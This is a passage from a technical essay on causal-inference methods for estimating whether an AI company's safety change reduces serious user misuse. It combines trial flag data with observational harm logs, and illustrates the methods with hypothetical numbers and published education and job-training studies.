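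Those choices also distorted the comparison of harm. The trial makes the distortion in flags measurable, and the second approach uses it to estimate and remove the distortion in harm. The logs record serious misuse in both groups, so flags don't have to stand in for harm. If the change stops some misuse without preventing any flags, accounts with the change do less harm in the logs than they otherwise would, and that reduction stays in the estimate after the correction. The approach therefore allows bypass effects, which the surrogate index rules out.

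In return, the logs must record harm that occurred under the change, so the company must already have deployed it. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) describes this requirement as the main practical difference from the surrogate index, which also works for new interventions.

The discrepancy in flags could also arise because the trial enrolled unusual accounts. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects on Long Term*, point out that the data can't distinguish this from confounding. They assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, potential outcomes have the same average and spread in both sources. An AI company can make this assumption credible by drawing its trial accounts at random from all its accounts. In extreme cases, the data can contradict the assumption. In the example's logs, 144,000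 accounts without the change drew flags, which is 1.44% of all 10 million accounts. If fewer than 1.44% of the trial accounts without the change had drawn flags, the two sources could not have described the same population.

### Latent unconfoundedness

The correction needs an assumption that links the distortion in flags to the distortion in harm. Athey, Chetty and Imbens propose latent unconfoundedness. Let S(1) be 1 if an account would draw a flag with the change and 0 if it would not, and let S(0) be the same for the account without the change. The assumption is

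W ⊥ Y(w) | S(w), X, O, for w = 0 and w = 1.

Among the accounts that would draw a flag with the change in place, some have the change and some don't. Latent unconfoundedness requires that both groups would do harm at the same rate if all of them had it. The same must hold for accounts that would not draw a flag, and for flags and harm without the change. The company may have been more likely to apply the change to accounts that were likely to draw flags, but among those accounts it must not have been more likely to apply it to the dangerous ones.

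An analyst can't apply this directly, because nobody observes S(1) for an account without the change. The trial shows how common each value is in the whole population, and that is enough. Let κ be the harm rate in the logs, calculated separately for accounts with and without the change:

κ(w, s, x) = E[Y | W = w, S = s, X = x, O]

For accounts with traits x, we first average the harm within each value of S(1), and then across values:

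E[Y(1) | X = x, O] = E{ E[Y(1) | S(1), X = x, O] | X = x, O }

Latent unconfoundedness lets us replace the inner average with the harm rate among accounts that really have the change, κ(1, S(1), x). Because the trial represents the same population, we can take the distribution of S(1) from the trial instead of the logs. Because the trial assigned the change at random, the trial accounts that have it show that distribution:

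E[Y(1) | X = x, O] = E[κ(1, S, x) | W = 1, X = x, E]

Repeating these steps for Y(0) and averaging over the traits of accounts in the logs gives

τ = E{ E[κ(1, S, X) | W = 1, X, E] − E[κ(0, S, X) | W = 0, X, E] | O }

The surrogate index has the same form but uses a single harm rate, μ(s, x), in both arms. Using a separate rate for each arm allows flagged accounts to be more or less dangerous under the change than without it.

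In the example, combining the separate harm rates from the logs with the flag rates from the trial gives

Without the change: 0.020 × 145 + 0.980 × 1.01 = 3.89

With the change: 0.014 × 163 + 0.986 × 0.98 = 3.25

The estimated fall is 0.64 cases per 100,000, or 16%, compared with 22% from the surrogate index. Its standard error is about 0.42, more than three times the index's, because each harm rate now comes from only part of the cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 34% fall to a 6% rise, so the company can't rule out that the change has no effect.

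This method's interval is wider, but the method gives some protection against changes that prevent flags without preventing harm. In the earlier hypothetical case, a change prevented 30% of flags and no harm, and the surrogate index wrongly gave a 22% fall. If the company had given that change to accounts at random, its logs would have shown 1.93 cases per 100,000 unflagged accounts with the change. The formula above would then give 0.014 × 150 + 0.986 × 1.93 = 4.0, which correctly means no effect. The example's logs don't fit that hypothetical, because they have 19 cases among the unflagged accounts with the change and it would lead us to expect about 38.

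### Class size in Tennessee and New York

Athey, Chetty and Imbens developed the method to study whether small classes help pupils in the long run. They used Project STAR, a Tennessee trial that randomly assigned 11,600 pupils and their teachers to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with an aide (Krueger and Whitmore, 2000). The trial began in 1985 with children entering kindergarten and lasted four years, after which all pupils returned to regular classes.

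The observational records came from New York schools and contained class size, third-grade scores and eighth-grade scores. The aim was to estimate the effect of small classes on eighth-grade scores in New York, using only the third-grade scores from Tennessee. The table gives the difference between small and regular classes, in standard deviations of the test score.

| | STAR, third grade | New York, third grade | New York, eighth grade |
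|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.181 | −0.087 | −0.183 |
| Adjusted for gender, ethnicity and free lunches | 0.157 | −0.048 | −0.074 |

Small classes raised third-grade scores in the trial, but New York pupils in small classes scored worse than those in larger ones. Schools had probably placed weaker pupils in smaller classes, much as the company in the example gave its safeguard to riskier accounts. Adjusting for recorded traits shrank the New York differences, but pupils in small classes still scored worse.

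The correction is easiest to follow in a linear model:

S = τ_S W + γ_S X + α

Y = τ_Y W + γ_Y X + δα + ε

Here S is the third-grade score, Y is the eighth-grade score, and α is everything unrecorded that affects the third-grade score, such as help from parents. The part of the eighth-grade score that α doesn't explain, ε, must be unrelated to class size in New York once α and X are held fixed. The analyst then takes three steps:

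1. Estimate τ_S and γ_S in the trial.
2. Subtract the estimated contributions of class size and background from each New York pupil's third-grade score. The remainder estimates α.
3. In the New York data, regress eighth-grade scores on class size, background and the estimated α.

Athey and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.061 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018. The correction turned a negative estimate into a positive one.

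This figure has two parts. The coefficient relating eighth-grade scores to third-grade scores was 0.640, so the trial's third-grade gain of 0.157 contributes about 0.100. Among New York pupils with the same third-grade score, those from small classes scored 0.039 lower in eighth grade, with a standard error of 0.002. Adding the two parts gives 0.061. Athey and colleagues take the −0.039 as evidence that class size also affects eighth-grade scores through channels that third-grade scores don't capture, and therefore that surrogacy fails.

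Another possibility is that schools placed pupils in small classes because of problems that showed up only later. In that case, the −0.039 is leftover confounding and the true effect is closer to 0.100. Latent unconfoundedness rules out this explanation by assumption. The company's logs have the same ambiguity.

*The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), a later version of the study, extends the method to high school graduation. This is closer to the problem of flags and harm, since a test score and a diploma are different kinds of outcome. Before correction, small third-grade classes were associated with a graduation rate 1.76 percentage points lower, according to the figures that Chetty and Imai present. Controlling for recorded traits did not change the uncorrected estimates. After correction, a 25% cut in class size raised the graduation rate by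 0.7 points. The corrected estimates for test scores matched the results of the STAR trial, but there was no trial result for graduation to compare with.

### Equi-confounding

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation of Long-Term Causal*, link the two distortions in another way. They assume that confounding has the same effect on both outcomes, which they call equi-confounding. In its additive version, for w = 0 and w = 1,

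E[S(w) | W = 1, O] − E[S(w) | W = 0, O] = E[Y(w) | W = 1, O] − E[Y(w) | W = 0, O]

Each side is the gap that would exist between the two groups if everyone were treated alike. The estimate follows by subtraction:

effect on Y = gap in Y in the logs − (gap in S in the logs − effect on S in the trial)

Economists make a similar assumption in difference-in-differences studies, where they use the gap between two groups before a policy starts to correct the gap afterwards. This method requires an early measurement that the policy can't have affected. Flags and third-grade scores are measured after treatment begins, so Ghassami and colleagues use the trial to remove the treatment's effect from these measurements before using them to make the correction.

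With the adjusted class-size figures, the additive version gives −0.074 − (−0.048 − 0.157) = 0.131, about twice the estimate from latent unconfoundedness. The two differ because the additive version assumes that a disadvantage in third grade persists in full until eighth grade, while latent unconfoundedness allows us to estimate from the data how much of it persists.

Ghassami and colleagues note that the additive version requires both outcomes to be on the same scale. Test scores in two grades are, but flags and serious misuse are not. The distortion of 1.4 percentage points in the flag rate is 1,400 accounts per 100,000. Subtracting it from the gap in harm, which is 1.6 per 100,000, gives a fall of about 1,398 cases per 100,000. This is impossible because only about 4 accounts per 100,000 do serious harm, hundreds of times fewer than the estimated fall.

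They also propose a quantile version, which compares ranks instead of amounts. Suppose that if all pupils were in regular classes, the median score of those the schools had chosen for small classes would fall at the 40th percentile among the other pupils. The quantile version assumes that their median later outcome would also fall at the 40th percentile among the other pupils, and that the two outcomes would match in this way at every other rank. This holds if both outcomes always rise with a single hidden trait, whatever their units.

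Ranks work well for scores or earnings but are of little use for yes-or-no outcomes. All unflagged accounts share one rank and all flagged accounts share another, so the ranks contain no more information than the flag rate. The quantile version also holds exactly only if flags and harm are equally common, which rules it out here.

Using ratios avoids the problem of scale. The flag rate with the change is 1.44 times the rate without it in the logs, but 0.70 times in the trial. Dividing 1.44 by 0.70 gives a confounding factor of 2.06, so the company's choices roughly doubled the ratio in the logs. If those choices inflated the ratio for harm by the same factor, we can divide that ratio by 2.06 too. Harm in the logs is also 1.44 times as common with the change, so the corrected ratio is 1.44 / 2.06 = 0.70, a 30% fall in harm. The 95% confidence interval is a fall of about 11% to 45%.

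The estimated harm ratio equals the effect on flags in the trial because the logs contain the same number of harm cases per flagged account in both groups. There were 104 cases for 52,000 flagged accounts with the change and 288 for 144,000 without it, or 200 per 100,000 in each group. These counts include cases from unflagged accounts. If the rate with the change had been 10% lower, the estimated harm ratio would also have been 10% lower, at 0.63.

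### Where the 16% and the 30% part ways

The ratio version assumes that the company gave the change to 28% of the accounts that would do serious harm, the same share as for accounts that would draw a flag. At the trial's flag rate of 2.0%, 200,000 of the 10 million accounts would draw a flag without the change. In the logs, 144,000 of these are in the group that didn't get it, so the other 56,000, or 28%, must be in the group that did. The company gave the change to 20% of all accounts, so it clearly favored those likely to draw flags.

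If latent unconfoundedness holds, the company picked 28% of the harmful accounts that would draw a flag but only about 20% of those that would not. The two estimates differ on the harmful accounts that the classifier misses. The table shows how each method corrects the number of cases in the logs.

| Accounts | Share of group in logs | Share of arm in trial | Cases in logs | Corrected, latent unconfoundedness | Corrected, ratio version |
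|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the change, flagged | 2.6% | 1.4% | 85 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| With the change, unflagged | 97.4% | 98.6% | 19 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Without the change, flagged | 1.8% | 2.0% | 209 | 232.2 | 232.2 |
| Without the change, unflagged | 98.2% | 98.0% | 79 | 78.8 | 87.8 |

Among accounts with the change, flagged accounts make up 2.6% in the logs but 1.4% in the trial, so both methods multiply their 85 cases by 1.4/2.6. Latent unconfoundedness leaves the unflagged cases almost unchanged, because unflagged accounts are about as common in the logs as in the trial, but the ratio version scales them by the same factor as the flagged cases. The ratio version's corrected totals are 56 cases in the 2 million accounts with the change (2.8 per 100,000) and 320 in the 8 million without it (4.0 per 100,000).

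### When the two approaches bracket the truth

An analyst who can't decide between the two assumptions may want to treat the two estimates as a range for the effect. Park and Sasaki (2024), in *A Bracketing Relationship for Long-Term Policy Evaluation with Combined Experimental and Observational Data*, derive conditions that determine which estimate is lower. If those conditions hold and either assumption is true, the effect is at one end of the range. They compare latent unconfoundedness with additive equi-confounding, and consider the effect on those who received the treatment rather than on everyone.

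Their result has two conditions, both about outcomes without the treatment:

- Among untreated people in the logs, the expected change from the short-term outcome to the long-term outcome must not increase with the short-term outcome. Pupils with high scores in third grade, for example, must not be expected to pull further ahead.
- The short-term outcomes of untreated people in the logs must be consistently higher, or consistently lower, than those in the trial's control group. The analyst can check this in the data. If they are higher, latent unconfoundedness gives the lower estimate, and if they are lower, it gives the higher one.

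Park and Sasaki tested the result on the class-size data. Because STAR also recorded eighth-grade scores, they could compare both estimates with the trial's own estimate. For pupils eligible for free lunches, the raw gap in the observational records was −0.163. The estimate was 0.186 under latent unconfoundedness and 0.479 under additive equi-confounding, compared with 0.181 (standard error 0.044) in the trial. In three subgroups of Black pupils, the estimates under latent unconfoundedness were again statistically indistinguishable from the trial's, while those under equi-confounding were far too high in all three.

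This is good evidence for latent unconfoundedness in education, where a past test score contains much more information about a pupil than a flag does about a user. The result provides no evidence about the ratio version, which Park and Sasaki did not test.

The bracketing result does not cover the 16% and 30% estimates either, because they concern everyone and one of them uses ratios. The example does meet both conditions for the additive version. First, the expected change from flags to harm falls as flags rise, because unflagged accounts go from zero flags to a small chance of harm, while flagged accounts go from one flag to a chance of harm far below one. Second, the flag rate without the change is lower in the logs than in the trial. Latent unconfoundedness must therefore give the higher estimate of the effect on accounts that have the change, and it does, with a rise of 0.16 cases per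 100,000. The lower estimate is a fall of 998 cases per 100,000, so the bracket is correct but too wide to be useful.

For a single yes-or-no flag, the table above is enough to show that the ratio version always gives the larger fall in harm when the company has favored accounts likely to draw flags. This is because the ratio version then raises the number of unflagged cases without the change and lowers the number with it. The true fall is 16% or 30%, apart from chance error, if one of the two assumptions is right, but it can be outside that range if both are wrong.

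If the trial is representative, the change works much less well on the accounts the company was most worried about, which already have it. Of these 2 million accounts, 56,000 would have drawn a flag without the change and 52,000 did with it, a fall of 7%. For the remaining 8 million, the same arithmetic implies a fall of 39%, from 144,000 to 88,000. Latent unconfoundedness implies that harm among the 2 million accounts hardly changed, from 5.0 to 5.2 per 100,000, and the ratio version implies a fall from 5.6 to 5.2. Most of the estimated benefit would come from extending the change to the other 8 million.

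### How the company chose the accounts

Ghassami and colleagues consider latent unconfoundedness too strong for many applications. If an unrecorded trait influences both who gets the treatment and the final outcome, the assumption generally holds only when the short-term outcome reveals that trait exactly. In the linear class-size model, two pupils with the same background, class size and third-grade score must have the same α, so their scores can't also reflect luck on the day. Athey and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the hidden confounder can't have more dimensions than the short-term outcome. A yes-or-no flag can't distinguish between curious, reckless and dangerous users. Ghassami and colleagues consider their own assumptions more plausible, though not logically weaker. They also propose a method based on bridge functions, which can use noisy signals of intent but needs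 an additional signal.

Latent unconfoundedness can also hold when flags are a poor guide to intent, if the company chose accounts only by their tendency to draw flags. Park and Sasaki show this with a model in which people join a program when a weighted sum of their short-term and long-term outcomes without it falls below a threshold. The assumption holds for outcomes without the treatment if the long-term outcome has no weight, and generally fails otherwise. Even with no weight on the long-term outcome, additive equi-confounding also requires the change from the short-term to the long-term outcome to be unrelated to the short-term outcome. Both assumptions generally fail if people join because they expect to benefit, and the same would be true if a company gave a safeguard to the accounts it expected to respond best.

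For an AI company, the history of the rollout is therefore as important as the data. Suppose the company gave the change first to accounts that had already been flagged. If it kept a record of those flags, and some accounts with similar records did not get the change, the analyst can treat earlier flags as a covariate and compare accounts with similar records. The analyst can then use the trial to check this adjustment. Athey and colleagues show that, if the recorded traits account for all the confounding, accounts with the same traits and the same safeguard should be flagged at the same rate in the trial and the logs.

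If the company has deleted the earlier flags, the analyst has to use current flags instead, which are an imperfect substitute. An unflagged account with the change is more likely to have been flagged in the past than an unflagged account without it, and so is probably more dangerous. An estimate that assumes latent unconfoundedness doesn't correct for this difference, so it makes the change look less effective than it is. The ratio version can correct for it, but only if earlier flags were as common among accounts that go on to do harm as among accounts that go on to draw flags. If they were more common among the harmful accounts, the ratio version also understates the benefit.

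A rollout based on intelligence about particular users is much worse for both methods. Suppose 4,000 of the company's 10 million accounts belong to people with serious intent, a tenth of whom commit serious misuse without the change. As before, the classifier flags three quarters of these 4,000 accounts and about 2% of the rest. The police identify 1,000 of the 4,000, and the company gives them all the change. It then randomly chooses the rest of the 2 million accounts that get the change. The change prevents 30% of flags in every group and halves the harm.

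The logs would show 80 harm cases with the change and 240 without it, or 4.0 and 3.0 per 100,000. It would be hard to tell from the flag rates that anything was wrong, because 1,000 accounts make little difference among 2 million. The flag ratio would be 0.71 in the logs and 0.70 in the trial, which gives a confounding factor of 1.02. The change actually cuts serious misuse by half, but after correction the ratio version would estimate a 31% rise and latent unconfoundedness a 32% rise.

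A close match between the logs and the trial on flags is therefore only weak evidence that the logs give the right answer on harm. In the main example the match is poor, so the company evidently did favor accounts likely to draw flags. It may also have chosen some accounts because of intelligence about them, and the analyst could not tell from the flags how much bias that added. The people who ran the rollout may know whether it did this. If they kept a list of the accounts chosen for this reason, the analyst can examine those accounts separately.

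### Too few cases to check

The difference between this method's 16% and the surrogate index's 22% could easily be chance. Both methods would give 22% if the true harm rates with and without the change were equal among flagged accounts, and also among unflagged ones. The observed rates for flagged accounts, 163 per 100,000 with the change and 145 without it, come from only 85 and 209 cases. The first rate is 13% higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% lower to 45% higher.

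Reliably detecting a 13% difference would take about nine times as many cases among flagged accounts. The New York data included nearly 500,000 pupils with eighth-grade scores, enough to measure the corresponding difference with a standard error of 0.002. An AI company can't collect harm cases on that scale.

Chetty and Imai advise researchers to test any such method on outcomes whose answers they already know. The company could choose a more common harm, such as confirmed fraud, that both the trial and the logs record often enough. It would set aside the trial's result for fraud, estimate the effect from the logs with each correction, and see which estimate came closer to that result. A good match would support using that correction where the company chose accounts for the same reasons. The test would not reveal a problem if the company had acted on intelligence about a few would-be attackers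 who had nothing to do with fraud.

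## Third answer: measure hidden intent through other signals

Users whose accounts have the same flags can have very different intentions, and then no correction based on flags alone removes the confounding. A company usually has other information related to intent, such as an account's payment method or what its user asked about in the past. None of it measures intent exactly, so adding it as covariates would leave part of the confounding. Proximal causal inference is a family of methods that use such imperfect signals in pairs. These methods allow for intent affecting both flags and harm, and adjust for it without estimating what any particular user intends.

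### Two kinds of signal

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, ask the analyst to sort recorded variables by their role. Some are ordinary covariates, which affect both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The rest are signals of the hidden trait, and they come in two kinds:

- A treatment-side signal, Z, may influence who gets the treatment, but it is related to the outcome only through the hidden trait.
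- An outcome-side signal, V, may influence the outcome, but it is related to the treatment only through the hidden trait.

Their examples come from HIV treatment. Doctors have used the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, to decide whom to treat. The count is only a snapshot of the immune system's true state, which drives the disease, so it can serve as a treatment-side signal. A score on a memory and reasoning test can serve as an outcome-side signal of cognitive impairment, which affects both whether patients start treatment and how they fare later.

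For a safety change W, hidden intent U and ordinary covariates X, the conditions are

Y ⊥ Z | W, U, X

V ⊥ (W, Z) | U, X

Two conditions must hold among accounts with the same intent and traits. Z must not help predict harm once we know which accounts have the change, and V must not help predict Z or which accounts have the change. A variable that affects neither who has the change nor whether harm occurs can serve as either Z or V. We cannot test these conditions with the data because they hold intent fixed, and nobody observes intent.

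The method also needs some accounts with the change and some without it at every level of intent. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states this requirement alongside the other two. A company that applied the change to every account it believed to be malicious would violate this requirement.

### The bridge function

Suppose that 0.8% of accounts belong to malicious users. These users commit serious misuse at a rate of 500 per 100,000 without the change, and ordinary users never commit it. The overall rate is then 4 per 100,000, about the same as in the example. Suppose also that an outcome-side signal appears on 60% of malicious accounts and 10% of ordinary ones.

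A bridge function h assigns a number to each account according to its signal. We choose the numbers so that their average within each type of user equals that type's harm rate:

0.6 h(1) + 0.4 h(0) = 500

0.1 h(1) + 0.9 h(0) = 0

The solution is h(1) = 900 and h(0) = −100. Averaging h over accounts gives the correct harm rate for any mixture of the two types, although neither value is the harm rate of any real account. In the whole population, the signal appears on 10.4% of accounts, so the average is 0.104 × 900 − 0.896 × 100 = 4.0.

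An analyst can use this to correct the logs. Suppose the signal appears on 10.56% of the 2 million accounts with the change and on 10.36% of the other 8 million. The bridge then averages 5.6 for the first group and 3.6 for the second. The 3.6 matches the second group's recorded harm in the logs. The 5.6 is the rate the first group would have had without the change. Their actual rate was 5.2, so the change reduced their harm by 7%.

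To get the effect on everyone, the analyst also finds a bridge for harm under the change and averages both over all accounts:

E[Y(w)] = E[h(w, V, X)], for w = 0 and w = 1.

### Finding the bridge when nobody observes intent

In practice, the company doesn't know the 60%, the 10% or the 500. The treatment-side signal makes up for this. Suppose it appears on a tenth of the accounts without the change, and that the logs contain the following.

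| Accounts without the change | Number | Harm cases | Harm per 100,000 | Share with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Z | 800,000 | 144 | 18 | 11.8% |
| Without Z | 7,200,000 | 144 | 2 | 10.2% |

The bridge has to reproduce the harm rate in each row:

0.118 h(1) + 0.882 h(0) = 18

0.102 h(1) + 0.898 h(0) = 2

The solution is again h(1) = 900 and h(0) = −100, and every number in the equations comes from the logs. Subtracting one equation from the other gives h(1) − h(0) = (18 − 2) / (0.118 − 0.102) = 1,000.

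This works because the two rows differ only in their mixture of users. Malicious users own 3.6% of the accounts with Z and 0.4% of those without it. Since Z has no other link to harm or to V, a function that matches harm in both mixtures must also match it within each type. The general equation is

E[Y | W = w, Z, X, O] = E[h(w, V, X) | W = w, Z, X, O]

Z must shift the mixture enough that only one answer fits, a condition statisticians call completeness. When all the variables are categorical, each signal needs at least as many values as the hidden trait, so two yes-or-no signals work for at most two types of user.

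When the signals are numerical and the model is linear, the method consists of two ordinary regressions. The first predicts V from Z, the change and the covariates. The second regresses harm on the change, the covariates and the predicted V. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues point out that standard instrumental-variables software can do both steps, and that using the recorded V instead of the predicted one generally leaves the estimate biased.

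### Weak signals and small violations

If the signal V appeared on only 20% of malicious accounts, the bridge values would be 4,500 and −500. The correct answer would be the same, but the gap in V between accounts with and without the change would shrink from 0.2 to 0.04 percentage points. The analyst would multiply that gap, along with its chance error, by 5,000 instead of 1,000, so the standard error of the 5.6 estimate would rise from about 0.4 to 1.3. Even the stronger signal gives a standard error of about 0.7 for the estimated fall of 0.4, so the company couldn't distinguish that fall from zero.

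A small failure of the conditions causes a larger error, because ordinary users own over 99% of the accounts. Suppose V appeared on 10.2% of the ordinary accounts with the change instead of 10.0%, for a reason unrelated to intent. The estimate of what those accounts would have done without the change would rise from 5.6 to 7.6 per 100,000, and the apparent benefit would rise from 7% to 31%. More data would not remove this error.

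*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a pair of signals by the smallest singular value of a matrix that describes how the two vary together. When this value is close to zero, very different bridges fit the data almost equally well, so small errors in the data cause large errors in the estimated bridge. Statisticians call such a problem ill-posed. The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes extreme bridge values to make the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Weak signals may bias the final estimate less than older theory implies. In a numerical example in the paper, the standard bound overstated the bias about fiftyfold.

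### Early outcomes as signals of persistent intent

A company without outside signals may be able to use the short-term outcomes themselves, as Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022) do in *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*. They call confounding persistent when a hidden trait, such as lasting malicious intent, affects the treatment, the short-term outcomes and the long-term outcome. Latent unconfoundedness generally fails in that case.

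They divide the short-term outcomes into three successive groups, which for a company could be flags in three successive periods, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The first takes the role of Z and the last takes the role of V. Early flags may affect later flags and harm only through the flags in the middle period, once intent and traits are held fixed. The bridge solves

E[Y | W, S₁, S₂, X, O] = E[h(S₃, S₂, W, X) | W, S₁, S₂, X, O]

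An ordinary outcome-side signal must be one that the treatment does not affect, and flags break this rule in every period. The trial solves the problem, because it shows how flags are distributed with and without the change:

τ = E[h(S₃, S₂, 1, X) | W = 1, E] − E[h(S₃, S₂, 0, X) | W = 0, E]

The bridge can differ between accounts with and without the change, so the method allows for bypass effects. It needs the same kinds of logs and trial as the method based on latent unconfoundedness.

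Imbens and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, the California job training program. They used the San Diego data as the trial. For the logs, they sampled people from Riverside in a way that linked training to education, then deleted education from the data. The signals were employment in the first six quarters, grouped into three pairs, and the outcome was employment in quarter 20. They varied the strength of the confounding and drew 1,000 samples at each level. With regularization, their doubly robust estimator had a mean error 68% to 95% smaller than that of a plain comparison in the logs. The method based on latent unconfoundedness reduced the error by only 4% to 40%.

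Without regularization, the estimator sometimes failed badly. At one level of confounding, its median error was 59% smaller than that of the plain comparison, but a few extreme estimates made its mean error more than four times as large. A company that runs one study can't know whether its estimate is one of the extreme ones.

Employment probably suits this method better than flags do. Someone who had a job in one quarter often has one in the next, so the middle period captures much of what the first period contributed. But a user who gets dangerous instructions in the first week can stop using the model, draw no more flags and do harm months later. Early behavior then affects harm without going through the middle period, which the method assumes doesn't happen. Delayed enforcement causes a similar problem if reviewers act in the third period on flags from the first.

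### Logs that do not record the change

The proximal surrogate index of Hung and Chen works with logs that contain flags and harm but not the safety change, including logs that predate it. The confounding it addresses lies between flags and harm. V must be unrelated to the change, the flags and Z among accounts with the same intent and traits, and both the trial and the logs must record it. Z must be unrelated to harm once flags, traits and intent are fixed, and only the logs need to contain it. The bridge now depends on flags as well as V:

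E[Y | Z, S, X, O] = E[h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X, O]

The analyst calculates h for every account in the trial and compares the arms, as with the ordinary surrogate index.

In the earlier hypothetical case, a change prevented 30% of flags but no harm, and the surrogate index wrongly showed a 22% fall in harm. The proximal index corrects this error. With the malicious and ordinary users described above, harm depends only on intent, so the bridge is 900 or −100 whether or not an account is flagged. Since the change does not affect V, the bridge has the same expected average in both arms, and the estimated effect is zero, apart from chance differences in V that the analyst can adjust for.

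Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people that was evaluated with a randomized experiment. They split the participants at random into two datasets, a trial that omitted the long-term outcome and logs that omitted the treatment variable. The short-term outcomes were earnings and employment in years 2 and 3. V was whether a person held a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, and Z was whether English was their mother tongue. The table gives the estimated effects in year 4, with standard errors in brackets.

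| Method | Weekly earnings, dollars | Weeks employed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized benchmark | 15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Surrogate index | 7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Surrogate index with V and Z as covariates | 7.30 (3.69) | 0.84 (0.67) |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

The surrogate index estimate was less than half of the true effect on earnings, probably because trainees gave up paid work while they trained. More able people tend to earn more both early and late, so low early earnings usually predict low later earnings. The index therefore predicted lower later earnings from the trainees' temporary loss. Adding the two signals as covariates barely improved the estimate, while using them to build a bridge brought it close to the benchmark.

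The evidence is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% interval for the proximal estimate of earnings runs from about $1 to $32 a week, which includes the surrogate index's estimate of $7.05. The random split also ensured that the two samples were comparable, but a company's trial and old logs may not be. Mother tongue may also be related to later earnings other than through a hidden trait and early employment, since employers may pay more for fluent English.

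Like the ordinary surrogate index, the method assumes there is no bypass effect. Hung and Chen note that such an effect can't be identified when no dataset records both the treatment and the outcome.

This approach also assumes that the change does not alter intent. Repeated refusals might discourage a half-hearted attacker or provoke a curious user, and the safeguard would then partly shape intent. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) explains that conventional proximal methods don't directly apply to a hidden trait that the treatment changes, and develops a separate method for that case.

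### What a trial should record

A company that has not yet run its trial can measure intent there directly. It could have trained reviewers read each trial account's conversations and rate the user's apparent intent. Rating all 10 million accounts in the logs would cost far too much. Kawato works out when a detailed measurement in the trial can make up for its absence from the logs, and gives three rules for the design:

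1. The trial must also collect the coarse measurement that the logs contain, in the same way. Here that means running the same classifier on both.
2. The detailed rating must capture intent so well that, among accounts with the same rating and traits, flags say nothing more about who got the change or about the average harm.
3. The rating must have no more levels than the coarse measurement can separate. A yes-or-no flag supports only two levels of intent, while a severity score with four values could support four.

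Latent unconfoundedness must also hold given the rating, and ratings and flags must be distributed alike in the trial and the logs. To see how the two sources fit together, let D be the rating and π_w(d) the share of accounts with rating d that the company placed in group w. Leaving out traits, for each flag status s,

P(W = w, S = s | O) = Σ_d π_w(d) × P(D = d, S = s | W = w, E)

The left side comes from the logs and the last factor comes from the trial. With two flag values and two ratings, there are two equations for two unknown shares. Solving a matching pair of equations for harm cases gives π_w(d) multiplied by the harm rate at each rating. Dividing by π_w(d) leaves the harm rate, which the analyst averages over the ratings in each trial arm.

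Kawato also tested this design on Job Corps data, using earnings in year 3 as the detailed measurement and the share of weeks worked as the coarse one. In the observational samples, people with low earnings were more likely to receive training. The true effect on weekly earnings in year 4 was $19.50. The recommended estimator was too high by $3.33 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time. Two estimators that used only the coarse measurement were too low by $7 to $8. An ordinary regression was too low by $28.76, so its average estimate had the wrong sign.

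The second rule did not fully hold even in this test, because weeks worked still helped predict later earnings among people in the same earnings category. Kawato therefore derives bounds that allow flags to be informative about harm. In the Job Corps data, these bounds averaged −$5.91 to $30.27. They narrowed to $10.23 to $28.54 with the added assumption that people who earned more in year 3 also earn more on average in year 4.

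For a rare harm, the bounds without such an assumption can be very wide. Suppose the company gave the change to half of the accounts with a high intent rating and a fifth of the rest. There are so few harm cases that all of them could come from accounts with either rating. The 288 cases without the change could then imply 360 to 576 cases if no account had it, and the 104 cases with the change could imply 208 to 520 if every account did. The change could lower harm by as much as 3.7 cases per 100,000 or raise it by as much as 1.6.

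The second rule would fail if the company chose accounts for the change based on their earlier flags. Two users with the same intent rating but different writing habits would then have had different chances of getting the change, so current flags would still help predict who has it.

### Which signals a company could use

Account age looks promising as a signal of intent because people who lose an account for misuse often open another. It fails as an outcome-side signal if the company gave the change to new accounts first, since age then affects who gets the change. It may fail as a treatment-side signal if older accounts have higher usage limits, which make harm easier whatever the user's intent. In either case, it is safer to treat age as an ordinary covariate.

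Payment patterns, such as prepaid cards or frequent changes of card, are better candidates for Z. Z is allowed to influence which accounts get the change, so these patterns would still qualify if a risk system used them to choose accounts. But if paying users get more capable models, payment affects harm directly, so the analyst should compare accounts on the same plan.

An advantage of using the topics a user raised before the trial is that a later change can't have affected them. Similarly, *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021) uses earlier counts of tender joints as outcome-side signals of the disease's progress in a study of an arthritis drug. But topics are a poor V if they led to earlier flags that the company used in its rollout. For the proximal surrogate index, they must also be unrelated to current flags once intent is fixed. A crime novelist who asked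 about poisons last month will probably ask again and draw flags both times, without any bad intent.

Surveys and later reviews can serve as Z. The arthritis study uses a health questionnaire this way, despite patients' faulty recall, and Hung and Chen suggest surveys taken after a training program. A survey taken after the harm can't have caused it, but the harm can affect a later review. An investigator who knows that an account attacked a hospital will rate its intent as malicious, so the rating depends directly on the harm. Reviewers should therefore not know the outcome, and they should rate a random sample of accounts instead of only those that drew attention. Malicious users can also lie on surveys or decline to answer, which makes the signal weak. Neither surveys nor reviews can serve as V if the safety change has already altered the experiences or conversations they draw on.

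The two signals must also be independent of each other among users with the same intent. Past topics and a reviewer's rating both depend on what the user writes, so the crime novelist could score high on both. Payment data and past topics would share fewer such errors, provided the company did not use the topics to decide who got the change.

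## Fourth answer: trust a proxy that has tracked the harm in past experiments

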